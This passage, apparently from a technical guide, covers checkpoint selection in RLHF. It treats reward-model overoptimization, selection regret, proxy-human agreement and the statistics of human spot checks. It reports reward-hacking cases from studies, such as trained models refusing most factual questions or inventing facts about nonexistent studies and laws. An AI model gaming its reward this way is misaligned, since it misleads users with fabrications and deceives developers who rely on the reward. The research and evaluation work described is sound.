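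Measuring this with human raters would take a great many judgments, because the differences between checkpoints are small and each run must be measured many times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

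They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9. The gold reward, measured from the starting model's level, followed these curves:

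Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β describes how quickly that effect fades. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β), and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward rises by 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and returns to its starting value at d = 4.

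For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it fitted the rest of the runs well. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

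If the proxy's errors were random noise unrelated to quality, and both the errors and quality followed bell curves, some of the optimization would go toward noise, but the gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy score did. A gold reward that peaks and then declines therefore suggests that the proxy's errors grow as responses become less like those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

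The main limitation is that the experiments use a larger reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. The experiments show how smaller reward models built in the same way diverge from it, but real raters may disagree with all of them. The general pattern does occur with people, since human win rates in AlpacaFarm also rose and then fell.

### Stopping early by KL

In their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, which had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

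To choose a checkpoint, a team can record the KL divergence of every checkpoint alongside its reward, set a limit on the divergence, and keep the highest-scoring checkpoint below that limit. The limit is hard to set because it depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a limit for one doesn't work for the other. It also depends on the quality of the reward model, since larger reward models and more preference data both reduced overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Before it can trust a limit, a team therefore needs some human comparisons at different KL divergences, from the same kind of training and a similar reward model.

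Stopping early also assumes that the proxy is reliable near the starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows why this matters, using a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model has five possible outputs, each with a true reward and a proxy reward. Optimization multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(λ × proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger λ means stronger optimization. The table gives the results at the start, near the peak of true reward (λ = 6), and at the end (λ = 20).

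| Output | True reward | Proxy reward | Share at the start | Share near the peak | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16.0% | 55.3% | 19.5% |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 33.3% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

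The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones, d and e. Optimization first replaces the worthless output a with the excellent output c, which raises the true reward. It then moves on to d and e, and the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Only 4% of the starting model's outputs are d or e, so a test on that model's responses would probably have made the proxy look accurate.

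Wahi also tried a proxy whose worst error was overrating output a, the most common output. True reward fell from the start, and no stopping point would have been better than not training. The example shows that a proxy can be untrustworthy even when the KL divergence is small. It didn't involve a language model, and Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so it can't be used to estimate how often either case occurs.

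### Does more training have to make the model worse?

Work since Gao and colleagues suggests that a fall in quality is common under weak constraints but avoidable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and randomly reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. A KL penalty alone prevented overoptimization only when it was so strong that the final model was noticeably worse. The researchers did better by training five reward models and using either the lowest score or the average with a deduction for disagreement among the models. A KL penalty one-twentieth as strong then prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance.

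Collecting new preferences during training also reduces overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, collecting preference labels in each round for the latest model's responses to 1,000 instructions. A larger reward model again stood in for people. In the first round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds, quality stayed above that collapsed level even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

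The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restarting the language model from its supervised version each round. Models that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, so a late, high-reward checkpoint is a riskier starting point for the next round than its score suggests. The results also fit Meta's experience of updating its reward models repeatedly for Llama 2-Chat.

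Quality may also level off rather than fall as the proxy reward rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a moderate KL penalty. Every 10 steps, they scored responses to 500 prompts with both the proxy and a gold standard, which averaged the scores of two larger reward models. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward mostly levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed about the same while the proxy reward kept rising. The researchers attribute the lack of decline to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward did fall slightly.

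When reward keeps rising but average quality barely changes, choosing the last checkpoint sacrifices little quality, but its higher reward is almost no evidence that it is better. The average can also hide changes that people would care about. Before reinforcement learning, one model left 10% of simple factual questions unanswered. After training against one proxy, it left 67% unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. Another proxy rewarded confident detail, and after training against it, the same model invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% of tests, up from 83%. The ordinary evaluation prompts rarely included questions like these.

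The same experiments tested audits during training. The researchers replaced the proxy score of a random sample of responses with the gold score, and deducted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. When they audited 2% of responses, the final model beat the supervised model it started from in 67.2% of comparisons, hardly more than the 66.6% without audits. Auditing 20%, with a smaller penalty to keep its expected value the same, raised this to 71.4%. A language model judged these comparisons, so we don't know whether people would agree.

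Audits on this scale would be expensive with human raters. Each run generated about 307,000 responses, so even a 2% audit would need more than 6,000 human scores. Improving the proxy may be a better use of the money. With best-of-64 sampling, 42% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score when the proxy was trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% when it was trained on 80,000.

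They also tested using the lower of the scores from two reward models from different model families, which is close to the method that worked for Coste and colleagues. The resulting model won 61.4% of comparisons, fewer than with a single reward model. The two studies used different models, numbers of reward models and measures of success, so they don't show whether combining reward models helps in general. A team that relies on the method should test it on its own models.

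### Finding out which problem it is

A team can usually tell selection noise from proxy error by changing one thing at a time, starting with the change that takes the fewest resources. It should test at least the checkpoint with the highest reward and an earlier one with lower KL divergence.

1. Score both checkpoints on new prompts from the same source, using the same proxy.
2. Score the same new responses with a different proxy, preferably one with different training data and a different underlying model.
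3. Ask people to compare the two checkpoints' responses to some of those prompts.

Wahi points out that new prompts and a second evaluator catch different problems. Because step 2 keeps the responses the same, only the judge changes.

| What happens to the lead of the high-reward checkpoint | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears on new prompts with the same proxy | Selection noise | Use the new scores, and select on more prompts next time |
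| It holds on new prompts but disappears with a different proxy | An error in the original proxy | Consider the earlier checkpoint, and improve the reward model |
| It holds with both proxies, but people prefer the earlier checkpoint | An error that both proxies share | Keep the earlier checkpoint if the human result is clear |
| It holds with both proxies and with people | No sign of either problem on these prompts | Keep the high-reward checkpoint |

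Each step needs enough data to detect the lead being tested. Collecting enough is easy for the proxies. At AlpacaFarm's price of $12 per thousand simulated judgments, 2,000 new comparisons for each of two checkpoints would cost $48, and the standard error of the difference would be at most about 1.6 points. Human judgments are scarcer, so a human evaluation that finds no preference may just have been too small to detect one. If the team uses the new results to choose again, those results are no longer an independent test of its choice.

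A team without new prompts can split its old ones. Chang and colleagues choose a checkpoint on one half of their questions, measure its advantage over the last checkpoint on both halves, and average over 200 random splits. The difference between the halves estimates how much of the advantage was due to luck. Because each choice uses only half of the data, the estimate will usually be somewhat higher than the inflation from choosing on the full set.

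Teams need the same care when comparing a run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. Noise alone can produce a large gap that looks like overoptimization late in training. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and the team scored each on 200 prompts with independent errors, the highest score would still be about 6.6 points above the average of the last five. Scoring all six checkpoints on new prompts shows how much of the gap is a real decline as measured by the proxy, but it can't show a decline that the proxy doesn't detect.

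To find out which checkpoint people prefer, people need to compare the checkpoints with each other. If people would choose the earlier checkpoint over an outside model 65% of the time and the later one 58% of the time, a spot check of only the later checkpoint would look like a success, even though the earlier one does better.

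## Deciding what the human check is meant to establish

Claims about the model, the selection and the proxy are separate, and one comparison rarely tests more than one of them, though a successful spot check is easily read as evidence for all three. A team should decide which claim it wants to make before choosing what to show raters, because later analysis can't make up for a comparison that wasn't run.

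The table lists seven claims. The first four concern whole models and are ordered from easiest to hardest to support. The other three concern single judgments, single outputs, and the people and prompts outside the check.

| Claim | What people must judge | What a favourable result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen model beats its starting point | The chosen model against the starting model | Whether another candidate would have won by more |
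| It is not worse than the previous version | The chosen model against the previous version, with a margin fixed in advance | Losses smaller than the margin, and larger losses on particular kinds of prompt |
| It is the best of the candidates | The chosen model against rejected candidates | Any candidate that people did not see |
| The proxy ranks the candidates as people do | Several candidates, from early to late in training | The order of candidates too close to separate, and future training runs |
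| The proxy agrees with people item by item | Pairs of responses that the proxy has also judged | Whether the proxy's errors favour one model |
| The outputs show no gross exploitation of the reward | A random sample of the chosen model's outputs, one at a time | Rare faults, and faults that readers don't recognize |
| The result carries over to other prompts and users | New prompts and raters, drawn from the intended use | Uses and groups outside the new sample |

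### Better than the starting model, no worse than the last version

A win over the starting model shows that training helped, which it doesn't always do. In the experiment with nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model, though none was clearly worse. The best of the nine led the starting model by 38 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

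When a team compares a new model with its previous version, it often wants to show only that nothing got worse. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this, since 100 judgments leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. In their checkpoint comparisons, Chang and colleagues correctly treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive, not as evidence that the two checkpoints are equally good. To claim non-inferiority, the team has to decide before seeing the data what the largest acceptable loss is, and the result has to rule out anything larger. Even then, the result is an average, and would not have revealed a fault like Llama 2-Chat getting worse at rhyming poems.

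### Selection regret

Neither comparison tests the choice among candidates. Suppose a training run produces five checkpoints and we know how often people would prefer each one to the starting model. The figures are invented.

| Training step | Win rate according to the proxy | True win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 54% |
| 200 | 69% | 66% |
| 300 | 74% | 63% |
| 400 | 77% | 57% |
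| 500 | 76% | 55% |

The proxy chooses step 400, which would win 57% of the time against the starting model. Step 200 would have done 9 points better, and a checkpoint picked at random would have averaged 59%. A large enough human evaluation would still show that people prefer step 400 to the starting model, and the team would report that its selection had worked. But this comparison can't show whether the proxy chose well among the five checkpoints, because its result doesn't depend on the other four.

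The quantity that matters here is selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen model is than the best candidate:

regret = (highest true win rate among the candidates) − (true win rate of the chosen model)

All the win rates are against the same comparison model. In the example, the regret is 66 − 57 = 9 points. Regret measures how much the team lost by using the proxy to choose a candidate. This is more useful than knowing whether the team found the best candidate, because missing the best one hardly matters if the chosen one is almost as good.

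Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, measured regret for models that control robots, where they could test every checkpoint. Each simulated training run had 12 checkpoints, and they tried each one 200 times. When they scored checkpoints on held-out demonstrations, their proposed score picked the best checkpoint in 44% of runs, but the average regret was 8% of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. Validation loss picked the best in 31% of runs, with an average regret of 24%. The winner's curse tends to make regret measured this way a little too high. The same measure applies equally well to chatbots, although these percentages are not evidence about them.

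A team that can't collect human judgments of every candidate can still ask raters to compare the chosen model with one rejected candidate. If raters prefer the rejected candidate, the regret is at least as large as the gap between the two. If they prefer the chosen model, the team has ruled out only that candidate, and another could still be better.

The rejected candidate should preferably come from before the proxy's peak, since overoptimization makes an earlier checkpoint the most likely to be better. The runner-up by proxy score is usually a weaker test. In the example it is step 500, which people like even less than step 400, so the comparison would make the selection look good. Shortlists of the highest-scoring checkpoints have the same weakness. The top five on Kim and colleagues' score included the best checkpoint in 95% of runs, but if a proxy rewards a fault that grows during training,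 its shortlist will mostly contain late checkpoints with that fault.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly normally takes fewer judgments than comparing each with the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates in the example imply that people would prefer step 200 to step 400 about 59% of the time.

Comparing the selected checkpoint with the last checkpoint, the baseline Chang and colleagues used, shows whether selection helped, but it doesn't measure regret. In the invented example, the proxy's choice beats the last checkpoint by 2 points and still has a regret of 9.

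### Agreement on responses and agreement on models

A team that plans to reuse a proxy will want to know whether it can be trusted in general. A spot check makes it easy to measure item-level agreement, which is how often the proxy and a person make the same choice on the same pair. This agreement isn't enough to show that the proxy ranks models correctly, because two proxies can agree with people equally often and rank the models in opposite orders.

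Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 55 of 100 prompts, with no ties. Two reward models each agree with people on 70 of the prompts.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A, reward model picks A | 40 | 25 |
| People prefer A, reward model picks B | 15 | 30 |
| People prefer B, reward model picks A | 15 | 0 |
| People prefer B, reward model picks B | 30 | 45 |
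| Prompts on which they agree | 70 | 70 |
| Wins for A according to the reward model | 55 | 25 |

The first reward model makes 15 errors in each direction. They cancel, and A keeps its 55 wins. All 30 of the second one's errors favour B, so A drops to 25 wins and appears to be much the worse model. In general,

proxy's wins for A = people's wins for A + errors favouring A − errors favouring B

Item-level agreement depends on the total number of errors, but the ranking depends on the difference between the number of errors favoring A and the number favoring B. With 70% agreement, the proxy could give A anywhere from 25 to 85 wins. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the share of errors is smaller than the preference margin δ. With δ at 5 points, agreement would have to exceed 95%, far above the rate at which people usually agree with one another.

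Real proxies show the same pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 human comparisons of responses from 20 models. The comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. The benchmark measures how often a proxy agrees with single votes and how well its ranking of the 20 models matches the human ranking. The table gives four of the results.

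| Proxy | Agreement with single votes | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Baseline that favours longer responses | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The length baseline agrees with voters slightly more often than Nemotron does, but ranks the models far less accurately. When people preferred the shorter response, the baseline agreed with them only 6% of the time, so its errors mostly favor models that write longer responses. Skywork agrees with voters the least of the four but ranks the models most accurately, presumably because its many errors are spread more evenly across the models.

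Errors that favour one type of system can reverse a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared human and language-model judgments of rankers, which are systems that order search results. The language-model judges placed every ranker built on a language model above a group of reference rankers that human judges had put first.

An item-level check should therefore include responses from more than one model. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, validated its automatic judge on 300 answers, all from GPT-5.2. At least two people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched their verdict 92.67% of the time. This is good evidence about the judge's accuracy on GPT-5.2's answers, but it can't show whether the judge is more lenient with another system, which would distort a ranking. Four other automatic judges mostly agreed with the first, but they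 were compared on the same 300 answers, so their agreement can't show this either.

Model-level agreement has to be measured directly, and it varies a great deal from one proxy to another. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. They measured item-level agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column, calculated from the study's rank correlations, shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each judge put in the opposite order from people.

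| Judge | Item-level agreement (κ) | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted that item-level agreement would be low but the rankings would still be good, which is how many people read earlier work. Item-level agreement was low, but whether the rankings were good depended on the judge, and a team could not have known whether its judge ranked well without human votes. In this small group, item-level agreement and ranking quality do rise and fall together, so low agreement is a reasonable warning sign even though it doesn't determine the ranking.

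A second proxy is a poor substitute for those votes. On the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right about 22 and wrong about the same one, so their agreement added no information. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right about only 7. Requiring Luna to agree with either of the others removed most of its mistakes, but left only 8 of the 23 pairs with a verdict.

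A team needs human judgments of several of its own checkpoints before it can claim that the proxy ranks them correctly. Two or three are not enough, since a random ranking would put three checkpoints in the right order one time in six. With five, the chance falls to one in 120. Like AlpacaFarm's 0.98, a high correlation from a public benchmark can't replace these judgments, because the models in the benchmark differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints do.

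### What reward-model benchmarks predict

If a reward model's benchmark score predicted how useful it would be in training, a team could save some work by relying on human judgments that other people had collected. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra gave the name "objective mismatch" to the unproven assumption that a model's reward tracks its results in later evaluations. Researchers have since tested parts of that assumption.

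Preference Proxy Evaluations reports the most direct test, because people judged the trained models. The researchers generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and nine reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the researchers made a training set by pairing its highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one. They trained Llama on each set by DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified models. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models.

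The reward models that agreed most often with single human votes tended to produce the models people liked best. How well a reward model ranked the 20 benchmark models had almost no correlation with how much people liked the model it was used to train. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits its weaknesses.

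This is consistent with the case for model-level agreement, because training and selection use a reward model differently. DPO uses the reward model's choices between single responses, while selection uses its ranking of whole models. In their summary of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be the better measure for training and rank correlation for comparing models. A team may therefore have good reason to train on one proxy and select with another.

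The evidence for the prediction is thin. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the human results. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and even a true correlation of about 0.65 could produce a measured one of zero. The researchers also compared many metrics and prompt categories, and the best of many noisy correlations is subject to the winner's curse. They note that the results come from one starting model and from DPO, and that reinforcement learning may make overoptimization worse.

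Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, tested many more reward models, but measured the results with task benchmarks instead of human votes. In most of their own benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores on this benchmark predicted performance well in best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model only chooses among responses from an unchanged language model. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87.

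With PPO, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and found that low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Performance dropped when the reward model was built on a different line of models from the one being trained, or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. In those cases, some reward models with top benchmark scores gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results show how good a model each reward could produce, but not whether selecting checkpoints by that reward would have found the best one.

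*R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in only one. In the other, its average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. Someone who kept the checkpoint with the highest reward would have got a good model from one run and a bad one from the other, and could not have predicted this from the benchmark scores.

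*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a better score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better chat model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer and longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Accuracy is an imperfect guide partly because it treats every disagreement with people as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse because errors differ in how they affect training.

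A benchmark close to the intended task can predict results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. A team can reasonably use benchmarks to narrow its reward models to a shortlist, but none of these experiments supports using benchmarks in place of a human comparison between the team's own checkpoints.

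### Looking for gross failures

Some teams only want to know whether the model has learned a blatant trick, such as praising its own answers or repeating a phrase that the reward model scores highly. Raters can check for this without a comparison model by reading a random sample of the chosen model's outputs and marking each one that uses the trick.

Finding no faults does not mean that there are none. If a share p of all outputs has the fault, the chance that n independent outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 60 outputs,

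(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 4.9%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n outputs without a fault, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. If a sample of 60 has no faults, the rate could still be as high as about 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 fault-free outputs. If 1 output in 100 had the fault, a sample of 60 would miss it more than half the time. A small check is therefore useful for catching a trick that appears in most outputs, but weak at catching one that appears only occasionally.

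The calculation assumes that readers notice every case of the fault. If they notice only half, the limit for 60 clean outputs rises to nearly 10%. It also assumes that outputs are independent, so three responses to each of 20 prompts provide less information than one response to each of 60. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so the model that invented facts about nonexistent studies and laws would probably have passed a check on ordinary prompts.

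Reading the outputs with the highest rewards is often a quicker way to find a trick, because tricks that raise the reward tend to be concentrated there. A team can do this as well as reading a random sample, but should keep the two samples separate. The rule of three doesn't apply to outputs chosen for their high rewards, and faults among them don't show how common the trick is overall.

### Other prompts and other users

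The usual margin of error for a win rate accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn from a source, but not for a change of source. Suppose people prefer the chosen model on 62% of writing prompts and 46% of coding prompts. If the check uses three writing prompts for every coding prompt, the overall win rate is 58%. For users who send three coding prompts for every writing prompt, it is 50%, so the advantage disappears even though the model and people's preferences are the same. More judgments from the same source would only make the 58% estimate more precise.

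A team that knows how common each kind of request is among its users can reweight results like these, provided it has enough judgments of each kind. It can't correct for kinds of request that it never tested.

A different group of raters may also have different preferences. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku agreed with Chatbot Arena voters more closely than the larger Sonnet and Opus did. They say this means that Haiku's preferences are closer to the voters', not that its verdicts are more correct. Similarly, a proxy that passes a team's own spot check has matched only the preferences of the people who took part. If the model is meant for nurses or schoolchildren, only their judgments can show whether they prefer it too.

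## How many human judgments are enough

The number of judgments a check needs depends mainly on how strongly people prefer one model to the other. If they prefer it 70% of the time, 66 decisive judgments are usually enough to detect the preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 1,051. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be closely matched, so comparing them can easily take several hundred judgments or more.

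### Where the numbers come from

Suppose raters make n independent decisive judgments, and the true win rate of the chosen model is 50% + δ. The measured win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, or 5 percentage points for 100 judgments. At the usual 5% significance level, the team concludes that people prefer one model if the measured rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Two equally liked models would produce a result that extreme 5% of the time.

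Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true win rate lay exactly on the threshold for significance, about half of all checks would fall short of it. For 80% power the true rate has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and for 90% power a further 1.28. The margin therefore has to equal

δ = (z for significance + z for power) × 0.5/√n

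and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / 4δ²

With 1.96 for significance, this is 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90% power.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgments for 80% power | Decisive judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 49 | 66 |
| 65% | 15 points | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,051 |
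| 52.5% | 2.5 points | 3,140 | 4,203 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. Even with 90% power, one check in ten will miss a real difference of the size the team planned for. The formula assumes that the judgments are independent and that the team tests them only once, at the end. When these assumptions fail, the team usually needs more judgments than the table gives.

### What a check of a given size can show

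A team with a fixed budget needs to know how small a difference between models it can detect. The table gives the 95% margin of error near a 50% win rate, the number of wins needed for significance, and the chance of getting at least that many wins at two true win rates. Significance is based on an exact test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the judgments, in either direction.

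| Decisive judgments | Margin of error | Wins needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 60% | Chance of success if the true rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 21 (70%) | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 33 (66%) | 24% | 8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 61 (61%) | 46% | 13% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 115 (57.5%) | 79% | 26% |
| 500 | ±4 points | 273 (54.6%) | 99% | 59% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 532 (53.2%) | over 99% | 88% |

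Suppose people prefer the chosen model 60% of the time, and the team collects 50 judgments. The team needs 33 wins to find a significant difference but can expect about 30, and it will get 33 or more only 24% of the time. With one judgment on each of 30 prompts, the true win rate has to be about 75% for the test to find a significant difference 80% of the time.

### Intervals for small samples

The margins of error in the table come from the normal approximation, which treats the measured win rate as following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula and is available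 in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every score as equally likely.

The simulated scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the normal approximation is least accurate near both ends of that range. For 33 wins out of 50, it gives 53% to 79% and the Wilson interval gives 52% to 78%, so the choice between them hardly matters. For 28 wins out of 30, the approximation gives 84% to 102%, with an impossible upper limit, while the Wilson interval gives 79% to 98%. The choice therefore matters most for lopsided results and rare faults.

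Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion, after simulating samples of 15 to 100. In these simulations, the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, produced intervals that were too narrow in nearly every setting. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

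For a single comparison, Arawjo recommends a "mid-p" test, which is slightly less strict than the exact test because it counts only half the probability of the result that occurred. With 32 wins out of 50, the exact test gives a p-value of 6.5% and the mid-p test gives 4.9%. Either test is defensible, but the team should choose before it sees the count.

### Why a significant win from a small check is probably exaggerated

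Suppose the true win rate is 55% and the team again collects 50 judgments. A win is significant only if the observed rate is at least 66%, a margin of 16 points over 50% when the true margin is 5. Every significant win therefore overstates the margin at least threefold, and the average observed rate among these wins is about 68%. Roughly 3% of the significant results would favour the wrong model.

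*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) describes these problems using two terms from the statisticians Gelman and Carlin. A Type M error is the average factor by which results exaggerate the true effect, and a Type S error is the probability that they have the wrong sign. In a simulated experiment with very low power, significant results exaggerated the effect fivefold and had the wrong sign 6% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language-processing research, and also warned that significant improvements in small samples may be exaggerated or have the wrong sign.

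The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. The average win rate over all checks of this size would still be 55%, so a team can avoid this bias by reporting every check, whatever the result. Readers who see only published successes will still get an exaggerated estimate. The exaggeration is much smaller in larger checks, because with 1,051 judgments a win rate of just over 53% is significant.

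### How close real models are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same formula to several collections of human preferences. The main one contains votes from Chatbot Arena on 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive judgments. In 6 of the 34 pairs (17.6%), the margin was 10 points or less. The median margin in those six was 7.2 points, and detecting it with 90% power takes about 506 judgments. Lee writes in the introduction that margins of 10 points or less imply at least 500 judgments, but a margin of exactly 10 points needs only 263.

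The other 28 pairs were easier to tell apart. The median margin across all 34 was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect, so the abstract's claim that most comparisons have small margins doesn't match these figures. The warning about small margins still matters for choosing checkpoints, because checkpoints from one run are more likely to resemble the six close pairs than the rest.

Lee found close comparisons in other settings too. In the table, "close" means a measured margin of 10 points or less, and the last column gives the formula's result for the median close comparison.

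| Data | Comparisons | Share that were close | Median margin among those | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 18% | 7.2 points | about 500 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20% | 3.7 points | about 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 | 14% | 4.5 points | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena (programs) | 66 | 41% | 4.9 points | about 1,100 |

For images and programs, Lee's appendix gives about 1,600 and 1,364 judgments, which correspond to roughly 95% power instead of the stated 90%. The shares for images and programs are also rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 judgments. Two equally liked models would show a margin of more than 10 points in about a third of samples that small.

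Machine translation has a longer record of large human evaluations. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the evaluations reliably detected differences above 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was only 1.2. Wei et al. estimate that increasing power notably would take at least two to three times as many judgments, and accept that some differences will remain undetectable.

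### Whether choosing the prompts can save judgments

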